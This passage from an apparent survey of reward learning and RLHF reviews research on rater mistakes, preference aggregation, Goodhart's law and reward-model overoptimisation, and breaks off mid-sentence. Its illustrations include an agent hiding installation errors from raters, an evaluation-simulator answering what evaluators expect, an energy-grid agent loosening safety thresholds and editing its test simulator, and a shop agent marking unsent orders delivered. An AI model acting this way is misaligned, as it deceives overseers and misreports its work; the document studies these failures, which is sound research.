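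The Bradley–Terry formula also makes a normative assumption, that people pick the option they value more at least half the time. This excludes anyone who always acts against their values. The assumption is usually sensible, but it means that any systematic mistake is interpreted as a value. If raters pick confident answers because they mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model is trained to reward confidence as if raters valued it.

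A known mistake can help an observer learn what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, and the larger reward lies either up or down from them. A rational person moves away from the hole in both cases, so the observer can't tell where the larger reward is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for it, which reveals its location.

Another possible solution is to examine how the decision-maker reaches a choice internally. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob bets as if his is even stronger. Alice calls the bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. Her choice fits both explanations, although the two reward functions are exact opposites.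 If her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, she wants the money. But this method works only if an observer can tell what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to do with a brain.

The theorem matters little in the case of the faulty buckle, because any plausible account of the owner's rationality gives the same answer. It matters more for the nurse who picked the advice to resign after a bad shift. Sensible people could disagree about whether that choice was a mistake, and more data on the nurse's choices would not settle this without an assumption about which choices to trust.

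### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues keep the assumption that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but drop the assumption that they see everything. A rater forms a belief about what happened from limited observations, then chooses according to the average value under that belief. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this, so it learns how good an outcome looks to the rater.

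In their main example, an agent installs software, and the rater reads only a log. The agent can run a command that hides any error message. To use invented numbers, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −5, because the user will discover it later. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Installing with errors visible is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5.

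If the package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the job or hid a failure. A rater who assigns probability q to a hidden failure values such a log at −5q. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 3 − 2.5q on average, which is more than 2 whenever q is below 0.4. If q is 0.1, hiding errors looks better than not hiding them, at 2.75 against 2, and training makes it more common.

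Lang and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that the course of events fully determines what the rater sees. They compare a policy that RLHF wrongly ranks as best with a truly best policy that RLHF ranks lower. The first policy looks better but is worse, so the rater must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. They call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and hiding errors is an example. They call the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to correct an impression that was too low. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long meeting proving that last week's work was good, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

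The theorem holds even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It doesn't establish how often real raters are misled, which has to be measured by experiment. The gap would vanish if raters knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but such raters would have little need for the log.

A better remedy is to interpret the feedback in the light of what the rater believed. Let G be the true value of each course of events, and let B be a matrix of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each possible observation. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B, feedback can't distinguish G from

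G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is any possible change in values that averages to zero under every belief the rater might form. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent ran the command to hide errors. Suppose the rater thinks these two cases equally likely. Values of 6 for both give an average of 6, but so do values of 2 without the command and 10 with it. If a learner settles on 2 and 10, it will favour hiding errors by 2.5 to 0, despite having modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

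Lang and colleagues tested this remedy in four small simulations in which standard RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. They also proved that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

Nobody has beliefs about every state of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe raters as thinking in features. Each feature has a weight, which is how much the rater cares about it. The rater's score is found by multiplying each weight by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, then adding up the results. The true value is calculated with the same weights, but using the features that are actually present.

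In their example, a rater gives 4 to a piece of computer code that seems valid and −6 to another that is valid but has a security flaw the rater notices. The rater must therefore value a security flaw at −10. If the first piece of code also has a security flaw, which the rater missed, its true value is 4 − 10 = −6, so the two scores together are enough to correct the mistaken one. Without the second score, a reward model could assign flaws a value of +10 and fit the feedback equally well.

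More generally, the inference succeeds if adding and scaling the feature combinations that raters recognise can produce every combination that could occur. Lang and Forré also show that a developer doesn't need to know the rater's exact features. A broader model is enough if it can represent those features and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal workings of large AI models.

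This idea is promising because people may be able to reveal what they care about on easy cases without judging the hard ones. But it works only if someone or something knows that the flaw was there and that the rater missed it. It also assumes that values add up across features, which fails for someone who judges a life by its weakest aspect, unless the model includes the weakest aspect as a separate feature.

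### Honest answers and predicted verdicts

The AI system may know about a flaw that raters have missed, so developers could ask it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a system to report what it believes, even on matters its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that answer such questions differently.

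Suppose the question, Y, is whether a batch of buckles is safe, and an evaluator will give a verdict, E. An honest answerer reports the value of Y to which it assigns the highest probability, given everything it has observed. An evaluation simulator does the same for E. If the evaluator trusts a forged safety certificate, but customers' photographs show the buckles breaking, the honest answerer reports that the buckles are unsafe. The simulator, which may have just as much information about buckles, reports that they are safe because it predicts that the evaluator will say so.

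Training rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's verdict. A system is "robustly capable" if it gets the highest possible expected reward under every relevant distribution of cases. According to Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator if evaluators make *learnable* mistakes during training. Mistakes are learnable if, in some cases, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the system can observe. For example, if evaluators always trust one factory's certificates, a system that can tell many of them are false gets the maximum reward only by going along with the evaluators.

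Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If an evaluator presses the wrong button 5% of the time at random, the honest answer still earns the most reward on average. The theorem also assumes, among other technical conditions, that the answer affects the world only through the reward. Real systems rarely get the highest possible reward. If learnable mistakes affect one question in a thousand, an honest system loses only about a thousandth of its reward, so the pressure towards simulation may be weak.

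Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method doesn't favour any one of the systems that do perfectly in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator, because the simulator gives the same answers and gets the same reward as the intended system on every training question. The two differ only after training, when the first forged certificate appears.

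The theorem shows that the simulator may emerge, but not how likely that is. Anything learned from examples carries a similar risk, since many rules fit any finite set of cases and differ elsewhere, yet people and machines often generalise well. A simulator needs a model of the evaluator as well as the world, which could make honesty easier to learn. But a system trained largely on human writing has to model people anyway.

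The result covers strategies that use only feedback on behaviour and have no other way of favouring the honest system. Developers might get around it with tools that read a system's internal representations, or with a training method that they have good reason to think favours honesty. Friedl and colleagues do not prove whether either approach is possible. They also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Without this assumption, a system's model of the world might have nothing that corresponds to "safe", and it would be unclear what an honest answer would be.

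### When developers pool many people's comparisons

The best case also treats the raters as one person. Suppose a developer must choose between two chatbot behaviours. Option A benefits 60 people by 1 each and harms the other 40 by 5 each, while option B leaves all 100 unaffected. If everyone picks the option that is better for them, A wins by 60 to 40, and a fitted reward model scores it higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But the average benefit of A is (60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4, so people would be better off on average with B. With a billion users in the same proportions, A would harm 400 million of them.

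Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Here, the hidden context is the group each person belongs to. In the paper's example, students, most of them from well-off families, rate a chatbot that advises on university admissions. They find information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, less useful than other content, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but could badly hurt the students who need the grant.

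Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of options chosen uniformly at random.

Because of this, adding a third option can change how the first two are ranked. Let C be B with an irritating typo, so that everyone ranks it just below B. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% of the vote against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. B happens to be better for welfare, but it ranks first only because of which bad option the developer included. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the Borda count can reject an option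 that beats every other one head to head. A method that seems to measure preferences is also an election, and the developer's choice of options affects the result.

The 60–40 result depended on people choosing without noise. If each person instead followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with the benefits as their scores, the 60 people who slightly prefer A would pick it only 73% of the time, and the other 40 would almost never pick it. A would then win just 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score B higher. Noise helps because people who care less choose less consistently, so the consistency of their choices reveals something about how much they care. If people chose more decisively, as if all the benefits and costs were about 1.6 times larger, A would again win most comparisons.

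Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how far this can help. They put each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number β for how decisively people choose. *Distortion* is the highest average benefit that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

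(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. If β is 10, this is about 5.

The proof works by hiding a very good option among ordinary ones. Imagine a town of 2,100 people with β at 10. One special option would give 100 residents a benefit of 1 each and the other 2,000 nothing, for a total of 100. Every other option would give those 2,000 people 0.01 each and the 100 nothing, for a total of 20. When the special option is compared with another, the 100 almost always pick it, and the 2,000 pick it 47.5% of the time. These effects cancel out, so every pair of options splits the town almost exactly in half. Small adjustments make the split exact, and then no amount of data reveals which option is special.

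RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far training can move the policy, Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 25 when β is 10. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. A single set of scores can't fit everyone's conflicting choices, so the reward model is less accurate on pairs that people rarely compare, and the KL limit may then force the policy to choose between those options. The proof uses comparisons whose distribution is very different from that of the starting model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two distributions match.

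An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time. Even with a KL limit, its worst-case distortion is the lowest any method can achieve from one comparison per person.

Developers could do better by collecting richer information. If the same person made the same comparison many times, with independent noise each time, developers could infer from the choices how much that person cared. They could also ask people to rate the size of each benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on these ratings recovers the average benefit even when the context is hidden. In the first example, it would give an average of −1.4 for A and 0 for B.

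These numbers are useful only if one person's −5 means the same as another's, and economists have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense. Someone could exaggerate or use the scale differently. A developer also has to decide whether the average is the right target, since some people would reject a policy that badly harms a few even if it raised the average. Collecting more ratings could help estimate the average more precisely, but it wouldn't settle how to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

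## Proofs about optimising an imperfect copy of what people want

Suppose a developer overcomes all these difficulties and builds a reward model that is right about almost everything. How much harm its remaining errors do depends on how people use it. If the owner of the car-seat shop uses the model to check plans that the staff have drawn up, an error in one plan out of a million will hardly ever matter. But an agent might search all million plans for the one with the highest score. If the model mistakenly gives its top score to a terrible plan, the agent will choose that plan every time.

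*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a powerful enough agent can agree with people's ratings of every state of the world but one and still bring about the worst state. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of possible states and that people rate each from 0 to 1, with none rated a perfect 1. It copies people's ratings but changes the worst state's rating to 1, so the agent rates that state highest. If training allows even one mismatch, it can produce an agent with these ratings. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but rates the fourth, which causes a collision, as the best.

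People are safer if they would count many states as perfect, because the agent would have to be wrong about all of those states as well as the worst one. In a continuous world, though, Cross and colleagues show that no test based on random sampling is strict enough, because a disastrous spike in the ratings can always be thin enough for the samples to miss. They stress that they have proved only that such ratings exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they describe their own spike as unnatural. Other researchers have tried to work out which kinds of error are dangerous.

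### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

- **Regressional:** The proxy is what people want plus some noise, so the option with the highest score usually owes part of it to luck. If a basketball coach picks the tallest applicant, that person will probably be less exceptional at basketball than in height.
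- **Extremal:** Optimisation reaches cases in which the usual relationship breaks down. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** The proxy accompanies what people want without producing it. In an example from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, good answers tend to be long because they are informative. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and the policy learns to write longer answers that are no better.
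- **Adversarial:** Someone manipulates the proxy on purpose, as when applicants lie about their height. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this to a reward model, but expected that later ones might.

Regressional errors are the mildest. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier blog post, writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is noise. If V and X are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 4 points above average has a true value only 2 points above average, on average. A developer who knows this can halve the 4-point estimate, and higher-scoring answers are still better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal errors are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation goes far enough.

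Noise can also be dangerous if it is occasionally enormous. Suppose ordinary scores differ by only a few points, but a glitch adds a random bonus of between 0 and 1,000 points to one answer in 10,000, regardless of quality. This raises the average score by only 0.05 points. A developer who generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost always get a good answer. With 100,000 answers, about ten will have the glitch, and the winner will usually be the one with the largest bonus, so the search is hardly better than picking an answer at random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. In this example, the search would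 be harmful if the glitch mostly affected bad answers.

### Leaving something out

The errors in a proxy may be systematic rather than random. A video site can easily measure how long people watch, but not whether watching is good for them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective includes only some of the features people care about.

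In a simple case with invented numbers, people care equally about watch time and well-being, but the site's algorithm maximises only watch time. Both depend on the users' limited attention. The first extra point of watch time lowers well-being by 0.25 points, and each further point lowers it by twice as much as the one before.

| Extra watch time | Well-being lost | Net change for people |
|---|---|---|
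| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +1.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | +1.25 |
| 4 | 3.75 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 7.75 | −2.75 |
| 10 | 255.75 | −245.75 |

The algorithm helps at first, which could easily persuade the site's managers that watch time is a good target. It does harm later because each extra unit of watch time reduces well-being by more than the last, and the algorithm ignores that loss. Maximising well-being alone would fail too, because giving up watch time could raise well-being by at most 0.25 points, and the algorithm would give up any amount of watch time to get closer to that limit.

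Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every incomplete objective under two conditions. The first, loosely, is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough to cause net harm. If well-being in the example could fall by no more than 2 points, the site would never do net harm. When both conditions hold, full optimisation makes people arbitrarily worse off, whichever features the designer includes and whichever optimisation method the system uses. Their own example has four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and community well-being. People eventually become worse off than at the start, whichever two the designer includes.

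The model assumes that every good thing uses up some of the same limited resource. This is reasonable for attention or money, but an agent has no reason to stop being polite if politeness uses none of that resource. The result also requires an objective that never changes and an agent that can sacrifice any feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain if the agent leaves the omitted features alone, or if people revise the objective often enough and the agent doesn't waste resources.

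Cross and colleagues also report Neth's objection, from a 2026 review, that a proxy can be sensitive to everything people care about and still be too simple. This may better describe a reward model trained on thousands of varied comparisons, which has probably picked up some signal about each thing raters care about, but with the wrong weights.

The harm from wrong weights depends on the available trade-offs. Suppose an agent divides a shop's spare budget between safer packaging and faster delivery. Customers value a point of safety twice as much as a point of speed, but the agent values speed twice as much as safety. If every pound buys the same number of points, the agent spends everything on speed, and customers get half the value they could have had. If returns diminish, so that spending a share x of the budget on either one buys 10√x points, the agent spends a fifth on safety and the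 rest on speed, and customers get 80% of the best possible value.

The corresponding theorem from Cross and colleagues concerns efficient outcomes, in which nobody can improve one feature without giving up some of another. They prove that some proxy that rises with every feature will lead a powerful agent to the efficient outcome people like least. That outcome is worse in some cases than in others. In their example of a restaurant agent, it is a very large number of meals that satisfy nobody. Such an agent still improves any feature it can without reducing another, whereas the agent that ignores well-being has no reason to improve it even then.

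### Small average errors and large regret

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its average error on cases like those in the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy's regret on a scale from 0 for the best available policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with a low average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

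Their first result is encouraging. If every possible action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. But the error may have to be extremely low, because the limit depends on the rarest action. When an agent faces the same situation every time, the guarantee requires

average error < (largest acceptable regret) × (share of the rarest action) / √2

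where the error is a fraction of the whole range of rewards. If the largest acceptable regret is 0.1 and the rarest action makes up one case in a million, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues prove that nobody can relax this limit by more than a factor of √2.

A developer is more likely to set a tolerance for the reward model's average error in advance, such as 0.01. Suppose the training data for a shop's agent includes one case in 1,000 in which the agent marks an order as delivered before sending it. The reward model wrongly scores this at 1, above the 0.9 it gives to a prompt delivery, and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is about 0.001, well within the tolerance. An agent trained to maximise the score then marks every order as delivered and sends nothing, so an error that was rare in the training data now occurs on every order.

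Lukas Fluri's own summary of the work gives the example of a chatbot whose developers train a reward model to penalise answers to dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb. But the chatbot can write the same dangerous answer in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Some of these styles will be almost absent from the data, so the reward model can give one of them a high score and still pass its test.

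Collecting data more cleverly may not be enough. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and there are 100 harmful ways to behave that have no actions in common. At least one of them must make up 1% or less of the data, however the developer divides it. Fluri and colleagues prove that no distribution of data is safe in this situation.

The KL penalty used in RLHF doesn't remove the problem either. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to near certainty, the KL divergence is about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a scoring error of more than about 1.4 points outweighs the penalty. An error of that size in one answer per million barely affects average accuracy. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF can produce high regret whenever, for each prompt, the starting model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. This condition probably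 holds for most language models, which give almost all possible answers a tiny probability.

These are worst-case results, since a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use, which seems fair. The proofs show that a good average test score is not enough for a guarantee, and that a developer needs some other reason to trust the model on rare cases.

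### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to convey about what people want before a very capable agent could safely maximise the resulting objective. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how they come about. For example, a designer might reward a system for curing cancer rather than train it to copy doctors. Such objectives are appealing because the designer can ask for a cure without knowing how to find one.

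One example from Marklund and colleagues is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few power cuts and on the software passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer who foresaw these changes could forbid them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

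Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best that a policy can achieve if it reflects no information about the world or about what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but mostly harmless. *Primordial value* is the best that a highly capable agent can achieve for people if its goal has nothing to do with what they want. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit its goal, with terrible results. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and count performance below it as catastrophic.

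The theorem also depends on *attainability*, the probability that a capable agent would bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If a designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, describing one good outcome isn't enough, because the agent may be unable to reach it.

Suppose a diner with many allergies sends a robot to fetch dinner. Only one of a million restaurants will be open, and no dish appears on two menus. The diner must write the robot's instructions before learning which restaurant is open. Only 1% of dishes are safe, and the robot will bring whichever available dish scores highest under the instructions. If the instructions were unrelated to the allergies, dinner would be safe 1% of the time, so the primordial value is 0.01. If the robot brought nothing back, the diner would eat a sandwich from the fridge, which is probably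 safe. The diner sets the safety threshold at 0.5, so dinner must be safe at least half the time.

Theorem 1 gives the least information that the objective must contain about what people want:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here a is the highest attainability of any outcome, t is the safety threshold, and b is the baseline, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. In a case as simple as the diner's, the proof works with the primordial value alone, so b is 0.01. The bracketed part is a KL divergence, which here measures how far the agent must exceed the baseline. It equals 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Since a is one in a million, the diner's instructions must contain at least 2.33 million bits.

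The number is so large because the instructions have to work in whichever restaurant is open. They need about 2.3 bits for each restaurant to make a safe choice there likely enough, and the bits about one restaurant don't help with any other.

A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, so the diner would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons between dishes. If each answer had only a three-in-four chance of being right, it would convey at most 0.19 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 12 million comparisons. For comparison, a ranking of nine answers conveys at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings for InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts contained at most about 610,000 bits.

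Changing the numbers shows what drives the bound.

| Safety threshold | Baseline term | Highest attainability | Minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 210,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.6 million |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

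The requirement only slightly more than doubles when the baseline is a hundred times worse, but it grows a thousandfold when outcomes are a thousand times less attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a real coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and the argument depends mainly on whether the multiplier is that large.

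### Would a few general rules be enough?

Most diners would write "no nuts, no milk, no shellfish", which takes far fewer than 2.3 million bits and works in every restaurant. Theorem 1 excludes general rules like this by assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one dish reveals nothing about any other. But people's wants in different situations are related. The shop owner who objects to shipping one faulty buckle objects to shipping them all, and OpenAI's summarising models could apply what they had learned from Reddit posts to news articles. The 2.3 million figure therefore doesn't estimate how much feedback a real system needs.

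Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation, but only in an extreme form. It sorts outcomes into groups, where rewards are identical within a group and independent between groups. For the diner, all dishes with the same list of ingredients might form a group. Learning that one dish was safe would then show that every dish in its group was safe, but nothing about a dish with one more ingredient. The bound is the same except that attainability now refers to reaching any outcome in a group.

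Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so a whole group may be no easier to reach than one of its members. This is plausible for groups of very similar outcomes. But a broad group might almost always be reachable, such as all the outcomes in which the shop stays closed overnight and the owner decides in the morning. If people were equally content with every outcome in that group, its attainability would be close to 1, and the bound would fall from millions of bits to a few.

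The information can also come from writing instead of clicks. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people like, fear and regret. In raw storage, 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel. Not every bit of text reveals something new about what people want, but a language model learns from far more text than that.

Marklund and colleagues could reply that general rules work for familiar outcomes, but a very capable agent would find unfamiliar ones. "No nuts" doesn't exclude a newly invented protein that causes the same reaction. "The owner decides in the morning" could include cases where the agent spent the night preparing misleading reports for the owner. Each new kind of outcome might require another fact about what people want that nobody could derive from the earlier facts. The main dispute is over how many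 such independent facts there are, and neither theorem settles it. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

The theorems also assume that an agent fully maximises a fixed objective. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system may have learned habits that scored well in training without trying to maximise anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and say researchers still need to work out when such systems are safe. The theorems cover only objectives that score outcomes, so they don't apply to rules about actions, such as asking a person before doing anything irreversible.

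### A revised definition of catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which the same three researchers published in November 2026, replaces both baselines. In place of contemporary value, it uses *baseline value*, which is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent. In place of primordial value, it uses *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to what people want and follows the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

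They illustrate this with the computer game Minecraft, in which a player might spend years building a city out of blocks. Filling the world with random blocks is very simple to describe and would destroy the whole city. It would still be much better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia of spiders might be a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The researchers want a definition that includes careless destruction and doesn't require malice.

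The definition also makes catastrophe a matter of degree. In a small grid-based example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 would undo half of what people had. The regret scale that Fluri and colleagues use doesn't separate gains from losses relative to having no agent. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, having no agent is worth 0, and the worst policy is worth −1,000. A regret of 0.05 means a gain of 45, but a regret of 0.15 means a loss of 65.

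The November paper calls a definition based on an agent with an unrelated goal "problematic", and notes that an early version of the March paper used one. The difficulty is that such a definition depends on what the agent would do, which is not obvious.

This criticism doesn't affect the bound in Theorem 1. That theorem assumes rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, so any outcome chosen without regard to people's wants has the same expected reward. The old and new lower baselines are therefore equal in the cases the theorem covers. Outside those cases they can differ, and anyone who calls a result catastrophic because it is close to the primordial value now needs to argue separately that the primordial value is catastrophic.

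### Limited optimisation

The March paper also has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that pursues its objective under a KL penalty for moving away from a harmless starting point, much as in RLHF. By Theorem 3, however few bits the designer can convey, some objective within that limit, combined with some amount of optimisation, will do better than contemporary value. The main condition is that the harmless policies are not always equally good.

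This works because a weak signal is useful if the agent follows it cautiously. Suppose two ordinary plans are worth 1 and 0, and the agent would otherwise choose between them at random, for an average of 0.5. If a poor objective identifies the better plan 51% of the time, and the agent picks the plan it favours 60% of the time and the other plan 40% of the time, the average rises to 0.502. The gain is tiny, but the agent achieves it by choosing between ordinary plans, without searching for strange ones.

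The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right amount of optimisation, and it can't be found from the proxy's score alone. OpenAI's summarisation researchers found the turning point only because their labellers could tell good summaries from bad ones.

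## Experiments on reward models and trained systems outside their training data

To find the point at which a reward model's rising score stops meaning better answers, people have to make many comparisons between outputs from every stage of training, and repeat this for each new reward model. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI avoided this work by replacing the people with software.

### A reward model in place of people

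In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. To imitate human feedback, they built 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Each small model was a proxy for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for people, but the researchers could easily look up the true reward of any answer.

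The researchers optimised against the proxies using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Both methods move the system away from its starting point, and the distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

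With the average gold score set to zero at the start, the results fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α controls how quickly answers improve at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n works best at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt and raises the gold score by 1.25 standard deviations. At d = 5 the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimisation. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Reinforcement learning has to move further from the starting point than best-of-n to get the same improvement, but it also goes further before it does harm.

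Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000. The formula still fitted, which is better evidence for it than a fit to results they had already seen.

They think that regressional errors, which behave like ordinary noise, slow the rise but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, because further optimisation makes the answers less like those in the comparisons. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation if larger models cope better with unusual answers.

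Two of their other results are less intuitive. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance, so the more capable one did not exploit the proxy any faster, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

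The same problem occurs with some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the limit on movement was loose, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, declined less, and under one of the three methods it showed little or no decline.

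If the problem is that the model now writes different answers from the ones people rated, a developer could collect new ratings during training. The reinforcement learning formula predicts that k rounds of fresh labels would add βd ln k to the final score if α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a method that needs no new ratings. They paused training to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy would still be likely to write, and then resumed. With a gold model as judge, a small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under standard training.

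It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reweighting. Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights so heavily that a pair of answers would count less than 2% more even if it had become a million times more likely. They also moved the starting point for the KL penalty at each pause. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

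### How much more feedback buys

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help, but produced no tidy formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026 from a very simple model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement over the starting model is at most

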